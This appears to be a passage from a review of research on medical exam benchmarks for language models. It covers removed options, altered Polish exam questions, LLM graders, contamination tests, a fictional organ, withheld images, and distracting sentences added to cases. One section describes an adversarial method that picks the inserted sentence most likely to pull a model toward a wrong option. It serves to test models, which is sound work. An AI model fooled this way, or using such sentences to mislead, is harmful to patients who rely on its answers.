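All the scores may understate what the reasoning models can do, because the team saved money by running GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at low reasoning effort and the open-weight GPT-OSS models at medium. The team also ran each version of a question only once, with the reasoning models at their default settings, which let some randomness into the answers. Seven runs of an identical question would therefore not always agree. The team did not measure how often they would disagree, so nobody can tell how much of the inconsistency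 between versions comes from the format.

### Why the same model loses 3 points or 27

When the options were removed, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by only 4.3 points on MedQA, from 94.4% to 90.1%, and by 6.7 points on MedMCQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal found much larger losses, and the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. Both studies tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which lost about 27 points on Nananukul and Kejriwal's pooled questions but about 2 on MedQA and 6 on MedMCQA in the other study.

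Nananukul and Kejriwal graded free answers by having an LLM, Claude Sonnet 5, compare each one with the keyed answer. ReMedQA instead used Qwen3 32B, which was given all four options and matched the free answer to one of them. When none matched, a second model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the answer was valid anyway.

In the MedQA item about the man with pain on urinating, the keyed answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. A model might reply "non-gonococcal urethritis", the condition that this bacterium most often causes. A judge that sees only the keyed answer could fairly reject this reply because it doesn't name the bacterium. A judge that also sees lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis as options will probably match the reply to chlamydia, because the others fit it much less well. In effect, the judge does the elimination that the model would have done if it had seen the options.

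This would help to explain an odd result in the table, where MedGemma 4B scores 5 points higher without options than with them. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that distractors confuse small models. That may be true, but generous matching would produce the same pattern. The real drop in accuracy from removing the options probably lies between the two studies' figures, because one used generous grading and the other limited reasoning and kept unsuitable questions.

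Nananukul and Kejriwal also report that the two MedGemma models lost the most of all 12, at 40.0 points for the 4B model and 37.6 for the 27B one, and suggest that medically tuned models depend more on the options. But their scores for MedGemma 4B with the options present are hard to reconcile with ReMedQA's. They measured 85.6% on MedQA and 73.0% on MedMCQA, while ReMedQA's average across three question banks is 64.6%. For both to be right, the model would have to score about 35% on the third bank, the medical part of MMLU, which is the easiest of the three for the other models. Nananukul and Kejriwal also reached the MedGemma models through a different hosting service from the rest, and the service or its settings may have affected the result, so it is weak evidence about medical tuning.

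### Polish exams with four alterations

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, worked on a much larger scale. They collected 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, including official English versions of some. All have five options. A program sorted the questions by their wording and altered 68% of them in one of four ways:

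- **Multiple statements.** The original lists numbered statements and offers combinations such as "1, 2" or "2 only". The altered version drops the combinations, and the model must name every true statement.
- **Multiple answers.** The original includes options such as "answers A and B are correct". The altered version drops these, and the model must pick every correct option.
- **Substitution.** "None of the answers is correct" replaces the keyed answer.
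- **Open-ended.** The options disappear, and DeepSeek V4 Pro judges the free answer.

The team tested 21 models, though none of the leading commercial ones. The best performer, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77.3% to 47.0% accuracy on questions with one of the first three alterations. It scored 63.1% on the open-ended questions, but those were different questions, and the study doesn't report a score for them with their options included. So the higher open-ended score doesn't show that removing the options lowers accuracy less than the other changes do.

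The next table breaks down Qwen3.5-122B's results in per cent. Each figure is a plain average over the seven exam sets.

| Alteration | Original | Altered | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple statements | 73.5 | 48.5 | 25.0 |
| Multiple answers | 76.2 | 48.2 | 28.0 |
| Substitution | 79.8 | 46.0 | 33.8 |
| Open-ended | – | 63.1 | – |

The plain average gives small exams too much weight. Judging from the published percentages, the pharmacists' exam had just 21 open-ended questions, and Qwen3.5-122B scored 76% on them. Counting all of the roughly 1,770 open-ended questions equally would lower the model's overall average to about 59%.

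Accuracy fell on the first two alterations partly because lucky guesses became less likely. Lasik and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it named exactly the right set of statements. A random guess among five options has a 20% chance of being right, but four statements can form 15 non-empty sets, which lowers the chance to about 7%. A model that knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would fall from 73% to 69% for this reason alone.

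Partial knowledge also becomes much less useful. One original item gives three statements about chemotherapy and offers the options "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". Suppose a model can identify statement 3 as false but can't judge the other two. That rules out three options. Both remaining options include statement 2, so the model can infer that statement 2 is true, and it has a 50% chance of guessing the keyed answer, "1, 2". In the altered version, it has to judge statements 1 and 2 without help from the options.

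The exact-set score can therefore look poor even when most individual judgements are right. If a model judged each of four statements correctly 83% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole set right on about 48% of items, close to Qwen3.5-122B's score. A doctor who wrongly accepts one false statement out of four has still made a mistake, but a score of 48% doesn't show how small such a mistake is.

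Some of the lowest scores look like formatting failures. On the Polish exam for graduating doctors, Gemma 3 12B fell from 57.7% to 2.6% on the multiple-statement questions. Picking a set of statements at random would score higher, even with five statements to choose from. The same model scored 41.3% on the English version. The team restricted models' output to option letters or statement numbers where it could, so that a program could read the replies, but this failed with some models because of how they split numbers into tokens. The restriction also left models no room to reason before answering.

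The wording of the instruction alone can affect scores as much as any alteration to the questions. An earlier study of the same exams used a prompt that ended with a sample answer, "Correct answer is B". With that prompt, Qwen3.5 9B scored 2.4% on the English version of the graduating doctors' exam. It scored 78.5% on the same questions with a plainer instruction and restricted output. The same change raised the medically tuned Meditron3-70B's scores by an average of 39 points across the seven exam sets.

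MediPhi was the only model to improve on the altered questions, by 3.8 points across the Polish exams. Its accuracy on the substitution questions from the Polish exam for graduating doctors rose from 33.5% to 61.0%, but on the English version it fell from 63.5% to 20.1%. Lasik and colleagues attribute the gain to MediPhi choosing "None of the answers is correct" too often. The same tendency may also explain Llama 3.1 8B's high rejection rate in the CLEAR tests.

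### Can a language model grade the answers?

Results on open-ended questions depend on the grader, and the simplest automatic methods work badly. *MediQAl*, a set of French medical exam questions, includes some open-ended ones with short answers. On these, OpenAI's o3 averaged 82.2 and DeepSeek-R1 74.3 when an LLM graded the answers, but DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on two measures of word overlap with the reference answer. Some smaller DeepSeek reasoning models also invented answer options in their reasoning and then replied with a letter, which a grader couldn't interpret without seeing those options.

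An LLM judge avoids the problem of wording. Lasik and colleagues tested whether such a judge agrees with doctors by having six medical experts grade answers from four small or medium-sized models. They dropped one expert whose grades differed from the others' on a set of control questions. On the remaining 743 answers, agreement between the experts and the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was 0.65 by Cohen's kappa.

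Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each graded at random but kept the same overall rate of acceptance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers and the judge accepted 270, so *p*ₑ is about 0.56. A kappa of 0.65 then means that they agreed on about 84% of the answers.

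The same figures imply that the judge accepted about 83 answers that the experts rejected, and rejected about 33 that they accepted. Its grades would put the four models' accuracy at 36%, compared with 30% from the experts. Qwen3.5-122B's open-ended score may therefore be too high, though a stronger model may make fewer of the mistakes that the judge misses.

A physician reviewed 74 cases in which one expert had disagreed with a unanimous panel of seven AI judges. The AI judges tended to accept an answer that contained the expected information, even if a false statement followed. They usually ignored nonexistent medical terms, such as mixtures of Polish and English. But they were stricter than the experts when an answer addressed a different, reasonable reading of the question. This last problem is partly due to removing the options, which often show which reading the examiner intended. The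 experts also marked the question itself as unclear or invalid in 14% of all gradings.

Doctors don't always agree on grades either. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians graded answers from five models to 3,800 questions based on German study flashcards. Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61. The best of nine LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the physicians' majority view, while individual physicians averaged 0.71 against the majority of their colleagues. The Polish judge's 0.65 is respectable by that standard.

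However, agreement on the average answer doesn't rule out a bias towards certain models. Five of the German study's nine judges had also written the answers, and four of those five rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did. The physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, but seven of the nine judges abstained on no more than about 0.5% of answers. Philipp and colleagues therefore recommend that physicians check the grades before anyone relies on fully automatic marking.

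Nananukul and Kejriwal had an expert check their judge, and the expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts. But the expert was a veterinarian, and saw each verdict and the reason for it before giving an opinion, which makes agreement more likely. The Polish experts were simply told to grade the answer with the keyed answer beside it. The sample was also small. If the judge were wrong on 5% of answers, a perfectly accurate reviewer would still find at most one error in 50 about 28% of the time.

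## Do models answer from the options or from memory?

Models sometimes answer from the options and sometimes from memory, but neither explains most of the leading models' scores on text questions. A model can choose the right option without working through the patient's case by picking up cues in the options, remembering the question from its training data, or answering without something the question is meant to require, such as a scan. Researchers test for these by hiding the question, comparing old questions with new ones, or removing the image.

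### Hiding the question

In an options-only test, the model sees only the answer options. One item used by Cocchieri and colleagues asks which step a beating muscle cell most directly needs in order to relax. Three of the options describe an influx of sodium or calcium, and the answer marked correct is an efflux of calcium. A model that has never seen the question could choose the efflux as the odd one out.

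The team ran this test on three of its 11 models. The table gives their percentage accuracy with the original options, where random guessing would average 25%.

| | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU, medical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8 | 39.0 | 52.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.0 | 36.6 | 48.4 |

All nine scores are well above chance. After correction for guessing, they range from 15% to 36%. Only two models scored above 50%, the result highlighted in the paper's abstract, and they did so only on MMLU.

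An options-only score of 44% doesn't mean that 44 points of a model's normal score come from cues. Suppose a model works out the answer from the case on a share *k* of the items and falls back on the options for the rest, where its accuracy is *o*. Its overall accuracy is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*o*.

GPT-5-mini scored 94.4% on MedQA with the question included. If it guessed blindly on the items it couldn't work out (*o* = 0.25), the share it could work out (*k*) would be 92.5%. If it used the options as well as it did in the options-only test (*o* = 0.441), *k* would be 90.0%, so cues in the options would account for only 2.5 points. For a model that scored 65%, the same change in *o* would lower *k* from 53% to 37%, so cues can inflate a weak model's score much more. The 90.0% and 37% estimates assume that cues work as well on the items a model can't solve as on the others.

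Cocchieri and colleagues describe answers chosen from the options alone as unstable, because GPT-5-mini chose correctly in every version of the options on only 1.9% of MedQA items. But one version replaces the correct answer with "None of the provided options", which GPT-5-mini chose just 3.5% of the time. A model that can't see the question has no reason to reject all the medical options, so this version alone makes the combined score very low. The 1.9% is therefore weak evidence about whether the cues in the other versions are stable.

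### What the cues are

The wording of the options contains some cues to the correct answer. García-Hidalgo and colleagues measured how well such cues predict the answer in Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They used a simple statistical classifier based on 11 surface features of each option, such as its length, its position, and whether it contained a number, a negation or a word like "always". They trained it on three of the exams and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each exam.

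The classifier got 289 of the 839 items right, or 34.4%. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 290. Length therefore seems to be the only useful surface cue in these exams, and it adds about nine points over chance. One of the classifier's features was the number of words an option shared with the question, so its score was not based on the options alone.

If models relied on these cues, they should do better on items where the cues point to the keyed answer. The study found no sign of that. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.87 (95% interval 0.72 to 1.04), whereas reliance on cues would have pushed it above 1. But the models made few errors, which limited the test's ability to detect such reliance. The best of 12 configurations scored 94.8%, and all 12 answered the same 81% of items correctly.

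Other cues come from how the options relate to one another, as in the item about the muscle cell, and a classifier based on length and wording would miss many of them. Lasik and colleagues cite an earlier non-medical study by Balepur and colleagues, in which models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 options-only tests. Balepur and colleagues concluded that models sometimes infer a plausible question from the options. If the options are four treatments for high blood pressure, for instance, the topic of the question is fairly clear.

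### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

If models answered exam questions the way candidates do, the same questions should be hard for both. García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared the share of candidates who answered each question correctly with the share of the 12 model configurations that did. The two shares had a Spearman correlation of 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relationship.

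A correlation of 0.40 is partly a product of the models' high scores. When every configuration answers four-fifths of the items correctly, those items all tie for easiest, whatever the candidates made of them. To allow for this, the team simulated a panel of models that found the same items hard as people did but were uniformly better. In such a simulation, an item that a share *h* of candidates answer correctly has a probability *p* of a correct answer from a model, where

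ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = ln[*h*/(1 − *h*)] + Δ,

and Δ is the models' advantage. With an advantage of 3, a model would have a 95% chance on an item that half the candidates get right, and an 83% chance on one that a fifth of them get right. The team set Δ to match the models' real average. The simulated correlation was 0.63, with 95% of runs between 0.59 and 0.66, so the high scores alone do not explain a value as low as 0.40.

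This is fair evidence that some questions are hard for people and easy for models, or the reverse, but it is weaker than it looks because the 12 configurations come from only four models: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with two prompts. Configurations of the same model will share many errors. If the simulation treated them as independent, it would have predicted too high a correlation.

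When models got an item wrong, their answers looked more like people's, and the same distractors seemed to mislead both. Across 672 errors, models picked the candidates' most common wrong choice about as often as they would have if their errors had followed the candidates' pattern. The difference was 1.25 points, well within the margin of error.

### Testing for memory

The question may also have been in the model's training data. MedQA has been public since 2020, and many websites carry its questions, so some contamination is likely, but it is hard to measure how much this raises the score.

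Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question. The strongest models succeeded on about one question in four. They may have memorised those questions, but a model can also work out a question from a revealing set of options. Accuracy held up on the questions the models could not reconstruct, so their scores did not depend mainly on questions they could recite. A model could still recognise a question it can't recite, so the test does not rule out memory.

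Lasik and colleagues used a different method, the Data Contamination Quiz, on Polish final exams for medical and dental graduates. A language model first writes copies of each exam question with some of the words changed. The model being tested then tries to pick out the original. If it has memorised the exact wording, it should pick the original more often than its general habits of choosing would explain. The quiz gives a lower bound that corrects for those habits and an upper bound based on the raw share of originals found.

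The team took 200 questions from each of three editions. The table gives the estimated contamination in per cent.

| Edition | Bielik 11B | PLLuM 12B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 35B | MedGemma 27B | Meditron3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 17.0–24.5 | 13.5–19.0 | 17.5–18.0 | 8.6–9.5 | 6.6–15.5 | 9.5 |
| 2020 | 13.5–19.0 | 10.4–26.5 | 18.5–19.0 | 5.5–6.0 | 3.3–12.0 | 10.5–12.5 |
| 2026 | 12.5–23.5 | 18.0–20.0 | 13.5–18.0 | 9.6–10.5 | 4.7–9.5 | 11.0–13.0 |

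Older questions have had more time to spread online, so real contamination should produce higher figures for 2015 than for 2026. Lasik and colleagues point out that the figures show no such pattern. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, so it can't have been trained on questions first published in 2026, yet the quiz gives a contamination estimate of at least 13.5% for that edition. Unless the 2026 exam reused older questions, that figure is a false positive, and the similar figures for 2015 may be too. The models may choose the examiners' wording over the altered copies because it reads more naturally.

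Contamination also doesn't explain why accuracy fell when Lasik and colleagues altered the questions. MedGemma 27B had some of the lowest contamination estimates but one of the largest drops in accuracy.

The quiz tests only whether a model has seen the questions, and the answers are harder to find online. Its standard prompt also names the dataset, which may help a model recall a famous benchmark but is little help with a collection of exam papers. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), which found negligible contamination on Polish specialist exams, gives this problem with the prompt as a reason for caution. None of this shows that MedQA is free of contamination. MedQA is in English, has been copied far more widely, and comes with more than 10,000 training questions that developers can legitimately use.

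New exams test this more directly. GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models all came out before the Spanish exams of January 2026, and the best configuration still scored 94.8%. García-Hidalgo and colleagues caution that the models may still have seen the same or similar material, since examiners can reuse questions. But models also did about as well on new questions as on old ones in the Japanese exams, so leading models probably don't need to have seen the exact questions to score above 90%.

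### New questions for MedXpertQA

A test on harder questions gave a much less favourable result. Zuo and colleagues reworded MedXpertQA's questions partly to reduce the risk that models had already seen them, but the reworded versions have been public since 2025. Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, wrote 200 new image questions in the same style and compared models' scores on these with their scores on 200 public ones.

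| Model | Public questions | New questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5% | 64.7% | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8% | 64.1% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 62.7% | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 62.1% | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7% | 60.8% | 15.9 |

The drops in score are too large for chance to explain, since each has a margin of error of about 9 points with 200 questions in each set. Gemini 3.7 Flash went from first place to third, but the scores on the new questions are too close to rank.

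The falls would measure memory only if the new questions were as hard as the old ones, and there is good reason to think they are harder. Mercor gives no human scores for either set and doesn't describe any attempt to match their difficulty. Its research post on medical image questions, *The Image Was Normal. AI Saw a Heart Attack* (Sinha, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), calls the company's datasets "harder versions" of benchmarks including MedXpertQA's image set, designed to find where a model fails. It also invites developers to commission custom datasets built around their models' failures, so Mercor benefits when models do badly on its questions.

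An older model could help to separate memory from difficulty. If its training data ended before MedXpertQA came out, it can't have memorised the public versions, so any fall in its score would come from the new questions being harder. The effect of memory on a newer model would then be roughly

(*P*ₙ − *N*ₙ) − (*P*ₒ − *N*ₒ),

where *P* and *N* are accuracy on the public and new questions, and the subscripts stand for the newer and older models. If GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 14.8 points and an older model fell by 12, memory would explain only about 3 points. The five models in Mercor's comparison are all recent, so its results can't supply this check. Even an older model might have seen the exam questions from which Zuo and colleagues built the set, and its low scores on both sets could hide part of the difference in difficulty.

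### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

Griot and colleagues ruled out memory by testing models on an invented organ. A physician wrote a short account of the Glianorex, a fictional organ near the heart with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and then wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in all. The team also translated the questions into French. No model could have learned about the organ from its training data, and the team did not give the models the textbooks during the test.

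The 14 models still averaged 63.8%, or about 52% after correction for guessing. Two physicians scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, close to chance. They said they had to guess because the questions relied on invented terms and facts. They also rated the questions' quality at nearly 7 out of 7, so the questions did not look faulty to them.

DeepSeek V3, which the team studied in more detail, scored 70.1% with the questions and 46.5% with the options alone. Its written reasoning shows that it applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones. It also chose specific options over generic ones, reasoning that exam writers usually make the right answer specific. Sometimes it made up facts about the Glianorex, which more often led to a wrong answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed its score, and it showed no preference for longer options.

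These results show that a model can do well on a medical-looking exam without knowing the subject. They do not show that 64% of a MedQA score comes from answering this way, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions. GPT-4 Turbo tends to invent plausible facts about a fictional disease, and other models trained on similar text are likely to assign high probability to the same facts, an advantage doctors don't have. Questions that human examiners write about real diseases may give models less of this help.

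The models' scores were also closer together than MedQA scores usually are. GPT-4 Turbo beat the small Mistral 7B by about 12 points on the Glianorex questions, whereas Llama 3.1 8B trails the leaders by 27 points on MedQA. Models that scored higher on MedQA still tended to score higher on the Glianorex questions, and MedQA scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in Glianorex scores. Griot and colleagues infer that some progress on medical benchmarks comes from better pattern recognition. That is plausible, but a larger model may be better at both medicine and test-taking, and the narrower spread suggests that test-taking explains only part of the gap between strong and weak models.

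Two medically tuned versions of Mistral 7B, both trained on medical multiple-choice questions, beat the original model on the English Glianorex questions. Medical training can't have taught them anything about an organ that doesn't exist, so it must have improved their general medical reasoning or their exam technique. The gain did not carry over to French. Better reasoning might be expected to carry over at least partly, although training in English alone can also weaken a model's French.

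### Taking the image away

Image questions offer another way to be right for the wrong reason, since a model may answer from the text and ignore the picture. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on image benchmarks, including medical ones, with the images withheld. For every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy that the images provided. If *a*₀ is accuracy without images and *a*₁ is accuracy with them, the finding is that

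*a*₀ > *a*₁ − *a*₀, or *a*₀ > *a*₁/2.

A model that scored 80% with images must therefore have scored more than 40% without them. A weak model can meet this condition easily. One that scored 45% with images would meet it by guessing at random among four options without them.

Some questions describe the patient so fully that a doctor could answer them without looking at the scan. If a model scores highly on these without the image, the fault is in the questions as a test of image reading, not in the model. But *MIRAGE* also found that models confidently described details of images that did not exist, such as licence plate numbers and expiry dates. That is a fault in the model whatever the question, because a user would have no warning that the image had failed to load.

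One remedy is to compare a system's answers with and without the image, and to distrust an answer that doesn't change. In a companion study on heart images, a system that made this comparison stopped describing images it hadn't been given and kept its diagnostic accuracy.

The Spanish exams give a rough idea of how much a missing image lowers accuracy. García-Hidalgo and colleagues supplied the images for 24 questions in the medical exam but withheld them for 34 in the nursing and pharmacy exams. Compared with text-only questions, the odds of a correct answer were 0.33 times as high with the image supplied and 0.11 times as high with it withheld. For a model that gets 95% of text-only questions right, those ratios correspond to about 86% and 68%. So the models did worse on image questions even with the image, and still answered many correctly without it. The two groups of questions come from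 different exams, so the difference between them may not be due to the images alone.

Sinha and colleagues instead removed the text. They first gave six models a question with an image, about a 12-year-old wrestler who had a rash, felt tired and sore, and had recently hiked in a rural area. All six chose doxycycline, the treatment for Lyme disease, in each of five runs. The keyed answer was cephalexin, for a skin infection after an insect bite. When the models saw the image without the story, they chose cephalexin in 21 of 30 runs. They could evidently get the keyed answer from the image, but the story made them choose doxycycline.

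That example is weaker evidence against models than it seems. The answer key depends on the rash having no bull's-eye pattern, but early Lyme rashes often lack one. Doctors normally give weight to a patient's history, so one who heard about the hike might also suspect Lyme disease.

In the second, more serious published case, a 56-year-old man had stomach discomfort after a spicy lunch, normal blood tests and, according to Mercor, a normal heart tracing. In all five runs, all six models reported signs of a heart attack in the tracing. They recommended emergency treatment he did not need. One possible reason is that exam questions with a heart tracing usually show an abnormal one, so models trained on such questions may learn to expect a problem. Mercor chose both cases to illustrate failures, and two cases can't show how common such errors are.

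<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: this section omits the Nature Medicine stress test. The journal page was refused with an instruction not to seek it elsewhere, and I took that to cover the preprint supplied here. No page was supplied for the rerun on newer models, so its figures are omitted too. The section on tempting wrong answers already cites the same study as "The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI"; please check whether that passage should stay. -->

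## Does accuracy also fall when the patient case is altered and the options are left alone?

Accuracy also falls when only the case changes, but how far depends on what researchers add to the case. Adding ten sentences about a patient's hobbies and home life lowers the accuracy of the strongest open-weight models by about two points. Smaller models lose 20 points or more when researchers add a single sentence chosen to promote one wrong option.

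If models made more errors only when the options changed, the weakness might lie in test-taking, and doctors don't choose diagnoses from a list of four. Errors on altered cases are more relevant to practice, because patients' accounts of an illness include many irrelevant details. Adding an irrelevant sentence is also a cleaner test than writing new distractors, because it can't make a wrong diagnosis correct.

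### One irrelevant sentence

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, introduced MedDistractQA, which adds one sentence to each MedQA case. GPT-4o wrote the sentences around a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong option. There are two kinds:

- **Nonliteral:** the term appears in a non-medical sense, as in a remark that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer.
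- **Bystander:** the medical detail belongs to someone else, such as a relative or a pet.

In one bystander item, a drowsy man smells of alcohol, and his aunt mentions a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly chose low blood sugar as the cause of the man's symptoms and cited the candy as support.

Adding nonliteral sentences to the patient case lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 points across 29 models, and adding sentences about bystanders lowered it by 1.3 to 17.9 points. The eight proprietary models lost just under 4 points on average, and the 18 general open-weight models lost nearly 11. Models with higher MedQA scores usually lost less, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the most robust. Medical tuning made no significant difference overall, and neither did an instruction to ignore irrelevant information.

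Some of this may still reflect test-taking strategy. In another item, the added sentence is a joke that mentions single-stranded DNA, and GPT-4o called it a "hint" before choosing the option that contained those words. Exam writers seldom include a detail without a purpose, so looking for a clue in every sentence is a reasonable exam strategy. Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that models lack clinicians' ability to filter out noise, but they did not test any clinicians on the altered questions.

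### Everyday details and no options

In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2025) removed the answer options from 512 diagnostic cases in MedQA. They had nine open-weight models reason step by step and then write a diagnosis, which an LLM judge graded. They altered the cases in three ways: inserting ten sentences about the patient's everyday life, replacing words with clinical abbreviations, and rewriting the text in the loose style of a spoken case summary. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

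| Model | Original | Ten everyday sentences | Abbreviations | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.0 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.7 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 37.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 37.4 |
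| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9 | 29.5 | 35.9 | 35.5 |
| MedGemma 4B | 35.0 | 28.6 | 33.7 | 36.3 |

The everyday sentences lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 2.1 for each of the other changes. In one case, a man's kidneys fail after a heart procedure, and an added sentence mentions his new granite countertops. Llama 3.1 8B attributed the kidney failure to silica from the granite and diagnosed a complication of scleroderma, while gpt-oss-120b dismissed the countertops as irrelevant and correctly diagnosed cholesterol fragments blocking the vessels. The models were given no answer options, so at least some of the weakness lies in how they read the case.

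The content of the added sentences seems to matter more than the extra length. Adding blank space instead of the ten sentences did not change Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy. Adding one sentence lowered it by 3.5 points, and adding five lowered it as much as adding ten.

Many of the smaller falls in accuracy could be noise. The published significance tests appear to count three runs on the same 512 cases as 1,536 independent answers. If each case counts once, only the three largest falls caused by everyday sentences (Llama 3.1 8B, MedGemma 4B and Mixtral) are significant on the same kind of test. More might be significant on a test that paired the two versions of each case.

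One clinician reviewed the added sentences in 51 cases and found none that should affect the diagnosis. Another judged 51 rewritten cases equivalent to the originals. Cai and colleagues report no clinician review of the abbreviations, and the example they print changes "Two weeks" to "ll wks", which could also confuse a doctor.

### Sentences chosen to promote one wrong option

MEDQA-TD is a much harsher version of MedDistractQA. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B write eight candidate sentences for every wrong option, again about bystanders or in a nonliteral sense. The same model then answered the question with each suitable candidate added. For a candidate *c*, its preference for a wrong option *o* over the keyed answer *k* is

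*M*(*c*, *o*) = ln *P*(*o* | *c*) − ln *P*(*k* | *c*),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to an option. The team kept the candidate with the highest *M* and placed it just before the question. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology read 100 of the altered items and judged that none of the sentences changed the correct answer.

Nine open-weight models each lost an average of 19.5 to 29.7 points of accuracy across both kinds of sentence, compared with 7 to 13 on MedDistractQA. Reasoning helped only partly. Qwen3 8B lost 29.7 points without it and 20.5 with it. The models also chose the promoted option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they did on the original questions.

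Part of the fall in accuracy comes from searching for the sentence that lowers it most. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, choosing the option and the wording this way lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points more than picking them at random from the same candidates. All nine models scored 4 to 10 points higher when the sentence came earlier in the case.

Hong and colleagues also sorted the questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had first answered correctly by how strongly the model had preferred the keyed answer to the promoted one. In the quarter of questions where that preference was weakest, 57% to 78% of answers flipped to the promoted option, compared with 10% to 25% in the quarter where it was strongest.

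This result fits a simple model in which an answer flips when the added sentence shifts the scores towards a wrong option by more than the keyed answer's margin. Accuracy doesn't measure that margin, because a correct answer counts the same whether the margin is wide or narrow. Much of the fragility is therefore in answers that had narrow margins before the sentence was added. This could also explain why models with higher MedQA scores lose less accuracy, if their margins are wider. But even among the answers with the widest margins, 10% or more flip, which is still high when the added sentence is a joke or a remark about a relative.

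Two more results suggest that the added sentence works as a hint. Sentences that pointed to the correct option raised the average accuracy of four models from about 65% with no added sentence to 78.5%. The chosen sentences also pushed models towards the promoted option when the team removed the case and left only the question and options. Although these tests change the case, much of the effect comes from the added sentence's link to one of the options.

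### Cases told by the patient, and cases with a new answer

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a model to retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who described the illness through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 24 billion parameters averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinician's version, 54.6% on the financially strained patient's and 53.1% on the other patient's. Larger models were more accurate, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of smaller models.

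In one case, a patient with a form of dementia says that he does not see phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models wrongly chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. In the clinical version, where he is described as having no hallucinations, eight of the 11 answered correctly.

Three physicians found no missing or altered facts in 300 retellings. But the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, often added details such as a home remedy, and were generated with a more random setting, so the patient's voice may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy. Asking a model to rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary before answering cut the loss in accuracy from 9.8 to 4.7 points across the 11 models that could do so. The summaries also introduced errors, and 34% of those based on a patient's account gave an age the patient had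 never stated.

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when a change to the case makes that answer wrong. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases that are mostly the same but differ in a few key findings that change the correct diagnosis. Physicians judged 96% of 1,500 sampled pairs valid. The team reports that leading models diagnosed the first case well but often gave the same diagnosis for the second. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 missed the key symptoms completely.

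### How the falls compare with those from altered options

The table sets changes to the case beside two changes to the options. All the items come from MedQA.

| Change | Source | Models | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten everyday sentences, no options | Cai and colleagues | 9 | 1.5–9.4 |
| One sentence with a term from a wrong option | Vishwanath and colleagues | 29 | 1.3–17.9 |
| Case retold in a patient's voice | Singh, Deka and Chennareddy | 12 | 9.6 on average |
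| One sentence chosen to promote a wrong option | Hong and colleagues | 9 | 19.5–29.7 |
| More tempting distractors | Yang and colleagues | 6 | 14–20 |
| "None of the other answers" replaces the keyed answer | Bedi and colleagues | 6 | 8.8–38.2 |

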